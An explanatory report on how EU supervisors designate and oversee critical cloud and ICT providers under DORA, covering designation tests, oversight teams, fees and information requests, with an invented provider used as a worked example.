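# On-site oversight of critical cloud and ICT providers under the EU Digital Operational Resilience Act

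## Why financial supervisors oversee cloud providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), is a European Union law about the computer systems behind banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses. It has applied since 17 January 2025. Most of its rules apply to the financial businesses, which it calls "financial entities". They must manage the risks of their information and communication technology (ICT), including risks from suppliers, report serious failures and test their defences. The law also lets three EU authorities designate the technology suppliers that European finance depends on most, demand information from them, inspect their premises and recommend changes. The European Banking Authority (EBA) covers banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covers financial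 markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) covers insurers and pension funds. Together they form the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs).

Financial supervisors do not usually oversee cloud providers. They normally deal with firms that need a financial licence, and Amazon does not need one to rent out servers. They now oversee some cloud providers because of how banks buy their computing.

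### Many banks, few suppliers

A bank that uses the cloud rents computing from another company instead of buying and housing its own servers. It runs its programs and stores its data in that company's data centres, reaches them over a network and pays for what it uses. If card payments surge in the week before Christmas, the bank can rent more machines for just that week. The largest providers, known as hyperscale clouds, each manage an enormous number of servers across many countries as a common pool and rent portions of it to customers of every kind. A bank's payment system may share a building, and sometimes a physical machine, with a retailer's website. Few companies can afford to build a cloud of this size, so most customers choose among the same few providers.

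European Union legislators said that financial firms had come to rely on outside technology partly because it lowered costs and made expansion easier. By 2022 they thought it "inconceivable" to provide financial services without cloud computing, software and data services. For any single bank, choosing a very large provider is probably sound, since that provider can spend far more on security than the bank could. But if a large share of the EU's financial entities, which legislators estimate at roughly 22,000, run important systems on the same provider, one fault there can stop many of them at once. Supervisors call this concentration risk, and no bank can see its full extent from its own contracts.

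Switching providers is also hard, because there may be few real alternatives or the bank may have built its systems around tools that only one provider sells. Migration takes time, costs money, and can itself cause the kind of failure the bank wanted to avoid. The legislators considered strict caps on how much a financial firm may place with one provider, but decided against them "at this stage" because they did not want to restrict firms' freedom to choose their business partners. Firms therefore remained dependent on these providers, which made overseeing the providers more pressing.

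An outage in TARGET Services, the systems through which the euro area's central banks settle payments and securities trades, illustrates the risk of depending on an outside provider, although it did not involve a commercial cloud. On 27 February 2025 a storage component failed in a way that, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), nobody had seen before in similar systems anywhere in the world. The main payment system was down for about ten hours and the securities system for about eight. The central banks switched to their second site and checked the integrity of the data before they restarted. Some people received their salaries and pensions late. DORA exempts central-bank systems of this kind from its oversight of suppliers, so the case is only an analogy. But supervisors worry that a cloud failure could leave banks in the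 same position, relying on another organisation's hardware that they cannot repair and with no alternative system to use.

The ESAs' June 2026 report gives the first EU-wide count of major incidents under DORA. An incident is major if it seriously harms the systems behind a financial entity's critical or important functions. Financial entities reported 3,383 such incidents in 2025, and 29% of these stemmed from a failure at a third party, though that figure needs careful interpretation.

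- "Third party" includes ICT suppliers, but also other financial entities and infrastructure providers. It is not a figure for clouds.
- Each affected firm files its own report, so one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of "incidents". The TARGET outage alone helped to push up the February count. The 29% is a share of reports, and the share of distinct failures could be quite different.
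- The ESAs left out about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by the cutoff date of 5 February 2026.

The ESAs gave no separate figure for incidents that began at a critical provider, but they intend to link incident reports more closely with firms' lists of ICT contracts, which would help to produce one. The European Central Bank has a lower figure, which covers only cyber incidents at euro area banks. About one in five of these started with a third-party provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

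Most of the 2025 incidents were also fairly mild. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and only 30 disrupted more than a million transactions. But 1,056 had effects across a border, and about 8% of all incidents touched more than ten countries. Taken alone, these figures are only modest evidence for EU-level oversight, since outside failures are common and can cross borders, but firms usually contain them. The stronger argument is the risk of a long outage at a provider that thousands of firms share. Such outages are rare, so a single year of reports is a poor guide to how likely one is. The ESAs remain worried about this risk. Their autumn 2026 risk update, announced in the EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026), lists external dependencies among the key vulnerabilities of the EU financial system.

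### Audit rights, one contract at a time

Before DORA, supervisors reached the cloud through the bank. The EBA issued guidelines on outsourcing in 2019, and ESMA followed with guidelines on cloud outsourcing in 2021. The idea was that a bank should secure in its contract whatever it, and its supervisor, would need in order to check on the supplier. (The EBA's 2019 text is now giving way to guidelines on services other than ICT, which the authority published on 18 September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) explains.)

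Article 30 of DORA keeps this method for ICT contracts. It applies in full to contracts for services that support a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. These contracts must give "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" to the bank, any third party it appoints and its competent authority (the national or EU supervisor responsible for the bank). All three may also copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. The provider must cooperate fully, and the contract must cover the scope, procedure and frequency of audits.

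The parties may, however, agree on "alternative assurance levels" in place of a full audit if the audit would affect the rights of the provider's other clients. This could mean, for example, that the bank accepts an outside auditor's report instead of sending its own people. Such conflicts probably arise often in shared data centres. The smallest financial firms may also hand their audit rights to an independent third party that the provider appoints.

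In the law's preamble, the European Union's legislators acknowledged that financial entities often had difficulty negotiating terms that fitted their regulatory duties, and enforcing the access and audit rights they already had in writing. A hyperscale provider sells a standard service to all its customers, so a mid-sized bank that wants its auditors to inspect the premises is asking for an exception. The bank's last resort is to leave, but the provider knows that it cannot do so quickly or cheaply.

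Before DORA, a financial supervisor had authority over the bank but not its cloud provider, so when a provider was slow to answer, the supervisor could press the bank and the bank could press the provider. Even a supervisor with its own contractual right to inspect the provider held that right through one customer's contract. Suppose a French authority examines one bank's cloud arrangements and a German authority examines another's. Both may find them in good order without learning that the two banks, and several hundred more, would all stop if the same component failed. EU legislators found that national rules did not give supervisors the mandates or tools to understand such dependencies.

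The legislators reasoned that if numerous authorities each inspected the same provider with little coordination, they would still lack a complete picture, and the provider would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. The case for a joint overseer therefore rests partly on sparing providers this duplicate work.

DORA still uses the contractual method. A bank remains fully responsible for managing the risks its suppliers pose, including critical ones, and cannot substitute the work of the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) for its own.

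### The oversight cycle

DORA adds an overseer whose powers come from the law, not from what customers negotiate. One of the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) acts as Lead Overseer for each critical provider. A joint examination team of staff from the ESAs and the competent authorities carries out the oversight. The provider must cooperate, and the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty if the provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection.

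Oversight follows a yearly cycle, which the EBA's *DORA oversight* page divides into designation, risk assessment, planning, examination and recommendation. The fullest public account is the guide *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, which the three European Supervisory Authorities issued in July 2025. The guide has no legal force of its own, so the regulation prevails where the two differ.

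Every financial entity lists its ICT contracts in a register of information, and the ESAs use these registers to designate the suppliers that are critical to the sector. They designated the first 19 in 2025, as Sikder (2026) reported in *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. The overseers then assess the risks that each provider poses, using earlier examinations, incident notifications and what the competent authorities have noticed at the banks they supervise. Based on this assessment, they draw up an annual plan for each provider and an internal three-year plan that covers all of them. Each provider sees its own annual plan in draft and has 15 calendar days to explain how the planned work might affect customers outside finance.

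Overseers examine providers using methods that range from routine to intrusive. The lightest are regular meetings and reviews of periodic documents such as organisation charts, security test reports and audited accounts. Overseers can also request information, open a general investigation into a chosen risk, or carry out an inspection. For example, if the risk assessment raises doubts about how a provider tests its backups, the team might first review the provider's own test reports and, if they are insufficient, add an investigation or inspection of the backup arrangements to the plan.

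If the team finds a deficiency, the overseers can issue a recommendation, follow up on the provider's response and use the result in the next year's risk assessment. A critical provider must give the overseers access to its premises and files or face a daily penalty, but it does not have to follow their recommendations.

### Whose services the overseers may examine

Under Article 33 of the regulation, the Lead Overseer assesses how a critical provider manages the ICT risk it may pose to financial entities. The assessment focuses on ICT services that support those entities' critical or important functions, but it also covers services supporting their other functions where necessary to address all relevant risks. Under the guide from the European Supervisory Authorities, oversight excludes services to financial entities that are not ICT services as DORA defines them. It also excludes issues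 related to ICT services that the provider supplies to customers who are not financial entities regulated under DORA.

Overseers therefore cannot investigate a provider's customers outside finance, but they can inspect a building those customers share with a bank. The regulation expressly includes the physical security of data centres in the assessment, along with risk management, governance and testing, and a provider will often run these in the same way for all its customers. An examination team can presumably check the locks, the power supply and the procedure for software updates in a hall that serves customers of all kinds, because banks depend on them, but it has no mandate to ask what a retailer in the same hall is computing. The legislators also wanted oversight to preserve the confidentiality and security of customers outside finance, and the Lead Overseer must try to minimise the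 risk of disrupting their services. The EU's legislators were wary of wider use even within finance, and stated in the preamble that the framework should not be regarded as a new model for EU supervision in other areas of financial services.

That boundary matters for a second possible use of such inspections, which is checking AI developers' claims about training compute. Developers report this figure, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, themselves, and outsiders have little means of checking it. When a developer trains on rented machines, though, the cloud provider should have separate records, kept for billing and for running the data centre, of which chips the customer had and for how long. An inspector with access to both the reported figure and these records could compare them. DORA does not provide for this, because a developer that rents chips to train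 a model is, in that role, a customer from outside finance. The regime may soon extend to some AI companies. Officials who met in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct DORA oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*. Their concern, however, was finance's growing dependence on AI from outside suppliers, and a bank's heavy dependence on a model does not in itself give supervisors a reason to check the model's training compute.

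## How a provider is designated as critical and who oversees it

The overseers have powers only over suppliers that the ESAs have designated as critical. The ESAs review the candidates every year. By comparing the registers of information from thousands of financial entities, they can see how many banks depend on the same company and how large those banks are.

### Six numerical tests

Under Article 31 of DORA, the ESAs decide whether a provider is critical by considering how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) breaks these four criteria down into six quantitative tests and five qualitative ones. The ESAs apply the qualitative tests only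 to providers that pass the quantitative stage.

Every quantitative test counts only services that support critical or important functions. If 2,000 banks use a company's software only to book meeting rooms, the tests count none of those banks as customers.

Two of the tests depend on whether a provider's customers include firms whose failure would spread. EU banking law distinguishes global systemically important institutions (G-SIIs), the banks that matter to the world's financial system, from other systemically important institutions (O-SIIs), which matter to one country or to the EU. Authorities score banks on this importance. For other kinds of firm, such as clearing houses, the competent authorities identify which are systemic.

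Halvard Hosting, an invented company, runs core banking systems for small and mid-sized banks. We assume, for round numbers, that the EU has 4,000 banks with combined assets of €40 trillion. Halvard serves 480 of them and one clearing house that its supervisor has identified as systemic.

| Test | Threshold | Halvard's result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one category of financial entity, by number, that uses the provider | At least 10% | 480 of 4,000 banks, or 12% |
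| Share of that category's total assets held by those users | At least 10% | €6 trillion of €40 trillion, or 15% |
| Systemically important banks among the users | One G-SII, or three O-SIIs, or one O-SII with a score above 3,000 | Four O-SIIs |
| Other systemic firms among the users | One systemic securities depository, clearing house, trading venue or trade repository, or three systemic firms of other non-bank kinds | One clearing house |
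| Share of a category for which no other provider has the capacity to take over | At least 10%, unless the provider meets the migration test | 40 of 4,000 banks, or 1% |
| Share of a category for which migration would be highly difficult | At least 10%, unless the provider meets the capacity test | 440 of 4,000 banks, or 11% |

Halvard falls short on capacity but meets the migration test, and one of those two is enough. It goes through to the qualitative stage.

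Small changes to the example can reverse the result. If Halvard served only the ten largest banks, and these held half of all EU bank assets, it would have 50% of the category by assets but 0.25% by number. Its banking business would then fail the test, although an outage there could do far more damage. A provider needs to reach the 10% shares in only one category, and the share by number is easier to reach in a small one. If the EU had 15 clearing houses, two of them would make up 13% by number.

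Read literally, the criteria also require a provider to serve both systemic banks and other systemic firms. The Commission lists these as separate quantitative tests and requires a provider to meet all such tests, with an exception only for capacity and migration. On this reading, Halvard would no longer meet the criteria if it lost its clearing house, even if all 480 banks stayed. This may seldom matter, because a provider large enough to pass the other tests will usually have systemic customers of both kinds.

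The migration test is the hardest to apply. It divides the number of firms that would find it highly difficult to leave the provider by the number of firms in the whole category, not by the number of customers. For Halvard to meet the test for banks, at least 400 of its 480 bank customers must find it highly difficult to leave. A provider with exactly 10% of the banks would need this to be true of all of them, unless it could meet the test in another category. The Commission did not define "highly difficult". Some respondents to the ESAs' consultation had suggested more specific criteria, such as a move that is either impossible or both takes more than 12 months and costs at least 5% of the customer's IT budget. The ESAs have to rely first on the registers, so the result presumably depends a good deal on how candidly firms describe their own dependence.

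Industry objected mainly to the 10% thresholds. The memorandum accompanying *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of 22.2.2024* (Council of the European Union, 2024) summarises the objections. The ESAs had received 41 responses in 2023, and several respondents thought such low thresholds would produce a large number of critical providers. Others wanted higher thresholds at first, to capture the largest companies, and lower ones later. Some also complained that national supervisors had too much discretion over which firms to call "systemic", and that total assets were a poor measure for businesses such as fund managers and insurers. The Commission kept the 10% thresholds. The first list named 19 providers, fewer than some had feared, though the qualitative stage may have kept the number down.

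All six tests measure how much the financial sector depends on a provider. A data centre that hosted Europe's largest AI training run but served no financial firm would score zero on every test. A public authority that wanted to check training compute would therefore need another way to decide which cloud providers to oversee.

### Five questions of judgement

The qualitative stage has no thresholds. The ESAs consider:

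- how severely the loss of the provider's services would affect the firms counted in the first stage, and how many it would affect;
- whether the provider depends on the same subcontractors for services behind critical or important functions;
- how far the systemic firms that share the provider also depend on one another;
- whether the service is itself critical to what the customers do;
- whether real alternatives are lacking, for example because the market has few suppliers or the technology is proprietary.

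The question about the service itself separates services that a critical function depends on from those it could run without. For example, a bank's payment operation is a critical function, and both its transaction database and a tool for drawing up staff rotas might support it. Payments stop if the database fails, whereas a manager can replace the rota tool with a spreadsheet. Both could appear in the register as support for a critical function, so it takes someone who understands the service to tell them apart.

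This part of the assessment would probably go against Halvard. Core banking software is central to a bank's work, and Halvard's O-SII customers may settle payments for its smaller ones, so an outage could disrupt the smaller banks both directly and through the O-SIIs. But the ESAs could also conclude that most customers could operate from backups for a day or two. The Commission requires only a "positive outcome" and did not assign weights to the five questions, so two careful assessors could disagree about a borderline provider without either misreading the law.

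### Six weeks to reply

Once the assessment points towards designation, the Lead Overseer notifies the provider, which has six weeks to send a reasoned statement. Halvard might use the statement to show that the registers were out of date. If 100 of its banks had since moved elsewhere, its share would fall from 12% to 9.5%, below the threshold. The ESAs use the most recent data available during the assessment year or, where applicable, data they received by 31 December of the year before, so a company that is losing customers could plausibly make this argument. The Lead Overseer may ask for more information, due within 30 calendar days of when it received the statement.

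The ESAs then designate the provider through their Joint Committee, their most senior shared body, after a recommendation from a committee called the Oversight Forum. Each authority's board of supervisors also helps approve the designation, according to the ESAs' guide. The ESAs notify the provider of the designation and tell it when oversight will begin, which can be no later than one month after the notification. The provider must inform its financial customers, and it can appeal. The ESAs publish the list of critical providers and must update it every year.

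### Exclusions, corporate groups and volunteers

DORA exempts some providers from designation as critical, however many banks use them. It excludes financial entities that provide ICT services to other financial entities, and companies that serve only their own financial group, such as a bank's in-house IT subsidiary. Competent authorities are supposed to consider the risks from these providers when they supervise the financial firms involved. DORA also excludes providers already under oversight connected with the tasks of the EU's central banks. The ESAs' guide gives SWIFT, the bank messaging network, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades, as examples.

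DORA also exempts from designation providers that work in a single member state for customers active only there. If Halvard served 480 purely German banks from Germany, the ESAs could not designate it. As the exclusion is worded, a single customer with business in Austria would remove this protection.

A provider cannot avoid designation by splitting into subsidiaries, because the ESAs apply the criteria to the services of the whole corporate group. If Halvard sold through three subsidiaries with 160 banks each, each subsidiary would have a 4% share, but the ESAs would count the group's combined 12%. A critical provider that belongs to a group must name one legal entity as its contact point for the Lead Overseer.

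Under Article 31, the ESAs also consider financial firms' reliance on a provider through other suppliers, not just through direct purchases. A company that has never signed a contract with a bank can therefore become critical, for instance if it runs the data centres behind several banking-software firms.

A supplier that is not on the list of critical providers can apply to one of the three ESAs to join it. The three ESAs must decide together within six months of receiving the application. The EBA says this procedure lets a company raise information outside the regular yearly assessment, and encourages applicants to send an informal draft first. The application covers the services of the whole group. Delegated Regulation 2025/295 in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) requires the applicant, among other things, to describe the types of financial entity it serves and the places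 from which it serves them, and to list any critical providers that rely on it. An ESA that receives an incomplete application should reject it and ask for the missing information.

A provider that applies for designation pays a fixed fee of €50,000, which the ESAs keep if they reject the request or the provider withdraws it. The Commission wanted to discourage unfounded requests. The ESAs judge applicants by the same criteria as other providers, and also consider any additional information the applicant supplies. A provider might think the fee worth paying if it expected designation to reassure banks or to replace some of the separate questions it receives from national supervisors.

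### The 19 providers of November 2025

The ESAs published their first list on 18 November 2025. They had collected the registers, assessed the candidates together with national supervisors from all parts of finance, and considered the providers' replies, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). ESMA described a range of services "from core infrastructure to business and data services". The list is not simply a list of clouds, as nine of the names show:

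- **Cloud platforms:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft
- **Business software and IT services:** IBM, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services
- **Financial data:** Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group
- **Telecommunications:** Orange

FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* listed eight of these, and MLex's *AWS, Microsoft, others named key financial services providers by EU regulators* (2025) added SAP. The grouping is rough because IBM also sells cloud services and Microsoft sells a lot of business software. DORA excludes financial entities that provide ICT services, but the exclusion covers the regulated firm and probably not a separate data business in the same group, which would explain the London Stock Exchange Group's inclusion.

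The ESAs assess whole groups, but the list names particular legal entities. MLex identified the designated Microsoft company as Microsoft Ireland Operations. FStech described the companies it named as European arms, but according to the summary in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026), the list included some EU subsidiaries and regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. For example, a company in Dublin may sign the contracts with European banks while engineers in Seattle run the systems. DORA partly addresses this concern by requiring critical providers from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there.

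The ESAs must update the list yearly, so a new version is due towards the end of 2026. In July 2026, PwC Legal (2026) still described the 19 designated providers as an initial list subject to periodic review. On 3 December 2026, Business Quarter also referred only to those 19 and noted that they did not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

### AI developers as candidates

That report came from a conference in Paris the day before, where officials discussed how DORA was working and indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the designation criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the ESAs' joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The ESAs announced no designation at the conference and had no timetable for designating these companies. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) similarly reported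 that regulators signalled DORA could "eventually" reach them.

This is good evidence of what the overseers expect, but weaker evidence of when they will act. Business Quarter paraphrased Andries instead of quoting him, and did not name the interested companies or explain their motives. The lack of a timetable matters less because a developer that wants oversight can apply, pay €50,000 and receive a decision within six months. If one had filed a complete application on the day of the conference, the ESAs would have had to answer by early June 2027.

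Whether they would say yes depends on what banks use the models for. Business Quarter mentioned research, software development and customer operations. An assistant that summarises market news for analysts probably supports no critical function, so thousands of banks could use it without adding to the count. A model that decides which card payments to block as fraudulent is more likely to support a critical function. To pass the first stage, a developer would need its models to support critical functions at 10% or more of the firms in some financial category.

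Substitution may be the harder test to meet. Several developers sell general-purpose models, so few banks could say that no other supplier has the capacity to serve them. Difficulty of migration is a more likely ground for designation. A bank that switches models may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and convince its risk managers that the replacement makes no worse mistakes. The ESAs have little precedent for judging how often this is "highly difficult".

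A bank may also use a developer's model indirectly, as part of a larger service bought from a cloud or software company. DORA covers this in principle, since the ESAs can count indirect reliance, but the developer will appear in the figures only if the banks and their suppliers have recorded the developer's role in the service. The quality of the registers could therefore determine how critical an AI company appears if it sells mainly through others.

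The oversight probably covers some AI services already. A bank that buys one of Google's own models from Google Cloud is buying from a critical provider, so the overseers can presumably examine that service as they would a database. The oversight does not cover companies that sell models but are neither on the list of critical providers nor part of a group that is.

Supervisors had worried about this dependence for some time before the Paris meeting. Steven Maijoor, chair of supervision at the Dutch central bank, argued that more use of AI would mean more reliance on companies outside Europe, and saw "urgency", according to Bloomberg's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025). In July 2026 the ESAs issued a statement on the cyber risks that the most advanced AI models create for finance. The statement included advice to financial firms and an update on current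 and planned oversight of critical providers to address those risks (EIOPA, 2026).

### Which authority leads

The ESAs choose each provider's Lead Overseer by adding up the assets of all the financial entities that use the provider and seeing which authority's sector holds the largest share. If Halvard's bank customers have €6 trillion in assets, its insurance customers €1 trillion and its clearing house €100 billion, the banks hold about 85% of the total, so the EBA is the Lead Overseer.

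The number of customers does not affect which authority oversees a provider, so Halvard could sign up 1,000 small insurers and still answer to the EBA. The calculation also uses the firms' own balance sheets, so a fund manager with €500 billion of client money presumably counts only for the management company's own assets. The banking authority will therefore tend to oversee providers with a mix of customers, while EIOPA, the insurance and pensions authority, would oversee a company that serves mostly insurers.

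The choice of Lead Overseer has a limited effect on daily work because the three ESAs have pooled their overseers in a single joint directorate, which they describe as working as "one team". The Lead Overseer is still legally responsible for overseeing the provider and is its main point of contact, but the same directorate oversees both data companies and cloud providers, whichever authority formally leads. This should help the ESAs treat similar providers alike, and it means they don't need to recruit three separate groups of cloud specialists.

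Article 33 also addresses the problem of many supervisors approaching one provider. Once the Lead Overseer has adopted a provider's annual oversight plan and notified the provider, competent authorities may take measures concerning that provider only with the Lead Overseer's agreement. A national supervisor can still freely question its own banks about the provider.

### Joint examination teams

The joint examination team for each provider helps prepare the annual plan, assesses the information the provider sends, conducts investigations and inspections, and drafts the recommendations. A member of the Lead Overseer's staff coordinates the team.

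Staff from the ESAs and the competent authorities form the core of the team. The authority that supervises the provider under the EU's general cybersecurity directive can join voluntarily, as can one national authority from the country where the provider has its legal base. Members need expertise in ICT and operational risk. For an American cloud provider with an Irish subsidiary, a team might include EBA staff, bank supervisors from Germany, Spain and France, and an Irish official who already knows the company.

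Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/420* (2025), the national members remain employees of their home authority and keep their contractual working hours and place of work. They may serve full-time or part-time, and one person may belong to several teams. The Lead Overseer appoints them, but the home authorities choose whom to nominate. The Lead Overseer can ask for a different person only in justified circumstances, when the nominee does not fit the profile it needs.

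This arrangement allows people who supervise a bank to examine its cloud provider too, so they know what the bank depends on. It also allows one specialist in data-centre power systems to help five teams, without five authorities each having to hire one. But the overseers depend on the staff national authorities can spare. People who understand hyperscale clouds in depth are scarce, and cloud providers also want to hire them. An authority that shows it has no suitable experts is excused for the time being, although it should try to fill the gap before the next round.

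EU law sets no minimum headcount for the teams that examine providers. The Lead Overseer sizes each team according to how intensive the planned work is, how large and complex the provider is, which countries and types of firm use it, and what skills the examination requires. It must also consider continuity, because a team that changes completely every year would have to relearn the provider's systems. According to Eurofi (2026), the framework has been fully operational since January 2026, and the European Central Bank contributes a team of dedicated staff. Adding up the members of the 19 teams would overstate the workforce, since the same people can sit on several teams and some work only part-time.

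### The committees behind the teams

National supervisors also take part in oversight through the Oversight Forum. Its members are the chairs of the three ESAs and one senior representative of a competent authority from each member state. Observers include the European Commission, the European Central Bank and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Forum recommends which providers to designate, reviews the findings from all critical providers together once a year, and prepares benchmarks for them. The Lead Overseer must consult the Forum before using its main powers, such as opening an investigation.

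The yearly review should let the Forum see patterns across providers. If separate teams find that three cloud providers all restore backups too slowly, the Forum can identify a weakness across the market. It can also draw on independent experts, whom it selects through an open application process and who may not take instructions from governments or companies.

The Joint Oversight Network is smaller and more operational. The three ESAs, as Lead Overseers, use it to coordinate their plans and methods under a common protocol and to agree on the composition of the examination teams. Each Lead Overseer consults the network before an inspection. The network can ask the European Central Bank and ENISA for technical advice.

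The people who examine a provider's systems do not decide alone what happens next. National authorities have a reason to trust and use the results, since their own staff took part and their representatives discussed the findings. This arrangement adds time, because a recommendation may have to satisfy officials from 27 countries who supervise very different markets. The framework has been in full operation for less than a year, so it is too early to judge how serious the delays will be.

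### Who pays

The critical providers pay for their own oversight. Each year the ESAs estimate their total oversight costs, including designation, examinations, follow-up and the staff that national authorities lend, and divide them among the providers under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1505* (2024).

The 19 providers on the first list split the overall cost equally. If that cost were €19 million, an invented figure, each would pay €1 million, whether it was Amazon Web Services or a much smaller company. A provider designated later pays the same amount in its first year, reduced for the part of the year before its designation. With 73 days of the year left, it would pay a fifth, or €200,000.

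After the first year, a provider's fee depends on the revenue it earns in the EU from selling ICT services to financial entities. The ESAs use revenue from two years earlier, so the 2028 fee is based on 2026 revenue. They multiply the total cost by a coefficient based on that revenue. If the coefficient were simply the provider's share of all critical providers' relevant revenue, a company with 8% of the revenue would pay 8% of the total cost. Every provider pays at least €50,000 a year.

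Providers must supply audited figures by 31 December of the year before the fee falls due. Some companies may never have separated their sales to banks from their other sales, so the Commission set fallbacks. If a provider does not isolate its revenue from financial customers, the ESAs use its EU revenue from ICT services to all customers. If it cannot isolate its EU revenue either, they use worldwide revenue. The difference could be very large for a global cloud company, which gives it a strong reason to produce the narrower figure.

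Because the providers pay fees for their oversight, the law lets the ESAs add examiners without asking taxpayers for more money. The fees are meant to match the cost of the work, however, and the Commission can revise them if large surpluses or deficits keep recurring. Money is therefore unlikely to be the tightest limit on the regime. It will probably be harder to find enough people who can examine a hyperscale cloud and to persuade their home authorities to release them.

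## What information the overseers can demand and how it is kept confidential

Examination teams do much of their work at their desks, using documents and data that the provider sends them. Apart from inspections, they can obtain this material in four ways: regular monitoring, a simple request, a request by decision or a general investigation. Of these four, a provider risks a penalty only for refusing a request by decision or a general investigation.

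### Monitoring and voluntary requests

The meetings and periodic reports that make up regular monitoring continue all year and need no formal decision. The team collects the reports in a harmonised way, which lets it compare providers. It also checks whether the provider has acted on earlier recommendations.

The European Supervisory Authorities treat monitoring as the foundation of their oversight, but it is not on DORA's list of the Lead Overseer's powers. The provider's duty to take part presumably comes from a general clause in DORA (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022) that requires critical providers to cooperate in good faith. Breaching that clause carries no direct penalty, so if Halvard Hosting, the invented supplier of banking software, kept cancelling meetings, the overseers would have to use one of their formal powers.

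A simple request is the mildest way for the overseers to obtain information. It suits events not covered by the annual plan, such as an outage or a new kind of attack, when the overseers need facts before deciding whether to look further. The Lead Overseer must cite Article 37 of DORA, state the purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It must also tell the provider's representative that answering is voluntary, but that any answer must not be incorrect or misleading. The ESAs expect providers to reply, although a provider that misses the deadline faces no financial penalty.

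Even for a simple request, the Lead Overseer has to coordinate with the Joint Oversight Network and consult the Oversight Forum. These steps could be slow for a tool meant for unexpected situations, but DORA does not prescribe how the Lead Overseer must consult the Forum, so a quick exchange of emails may be enough.

Suppose the Lead Overseer asks Halvard how often it tests whether it can restore its backups. Halvard may decline to answer, but it breaks the law if it replies "every month" when it last ran a test 14 months ago. If Halvard declines, the overseers can repeat the question in a compulsory form. A false answer is more dangerous because it may persuade them to drop the matter while 480 banks go on relying on backups that have gone untested for over a year. Article 37 makes the provider fully responsible for incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, even if its lawyers supplied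 it.

It is less clear what the overseers can do to a provider that lies. Their only financial sanction is the daily penalty, which DORA calls a periodic penalty payment, and it does not apply to voluntary requests. When the Lead Overseer makes a request compulsory, it must warn the provider of the penalties for late or incomplete information, but not of any for false information. The overseers could argue that a false answer is incomplete because the true one is still missing. But the daily penalty would stop once Halvard corrected its answer, and DORA has no separate fine for misleading the overseers.

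The provider's main risk therefore comes later, when the overseers can open an investigation, compare the answer with the test records and, if they impose a penalty for obstruction, take the provider's intent and cooperation into account. Relying on these later steps would be a serious weakness in a regime for checking claims about training compute, where a provider might have a commercial reason to support a customer's false figure.

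### Requests by decision

The Lead Overseer can demand the same information by decision. According to the guide from the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the board of supervisors, the main decision-making body of each ESA, takes this decision. As with a simple request, the Lead Overseer must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline. It must also warn of the penalties and explain that the provider can appeal to the ESAs' Board of Appeal and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the decision.

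The provider must answer in full and on time. The Lead Overseer promptly sends a copy of its decision requiring the information to the Joint Oversight Network and to the competent authorities of the provider's financial customers. The copy shows what information the overseers requested but does not include the provider's answer.

The Lead Overseer cannot impose a penalty until at least 30 calendar days after the provider receives the demand. If Halvard received a decision on 1 March with a deadline of 8 March and ignored it, the daily penalty could not begin before the end of the month. That delay may be acceptable in a dispute over old audit reports, but during an outage the overseers would depend on Halvard to share information voluntarily.

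Both kinds of request cover only information that the Lead Overseer needs for its duties under DORA. A provider may offer an existing certificate or audit report, which the overseers may consider but do not have to accept as an answer.

### What the overseers can ask for

Article 2 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/295* lists 24 kinds of information that a critical provider must supply on request. The list is open-ended, so the overseers can ask for other information. The table groups the main items.

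| Subject | What the provider may have to supply |
|---|---|
| Customers and suppliers | Contracts with financial entities and subcontractors; the checks it makes on subcontractors before hiring them |
| Ownership and management | Group structure, major shareholders and market shares; minutes of board and committee meetings that concern services to EU finance; assessments of whether key staff are suitable |
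| Security and data protection | Access controls, encryption practices, plans for responding to incidents, staff training; foreign laws that apply to the personal data it handles |
| Locations | Data centres and all other relevant premises, including those outside the EU |
| Operations | Major incidents that affected EU financial entities; procedures for changing software, making backups and recovering from failures; ways for customers to move their data elsewhere |
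| System data | Extracts from monitoring and scanning systems, and from production, pre-production and test systems |
| Independent checks | Internal and external audit reports, certifications, results of simulated attacks |
| Finances and follow-up | Financial statements, ICT and security budgets, plans for correcting deficiencies |

Most of these items are documents that describe how the provider intends to work, while the system data records what its machines did. Halvard's backup policy may require a monthly test, for example, but the overseers would need the logs to check whether anyone ran it. They can ask for data from network, server and application monitoring, and for the results of vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known security flaws.

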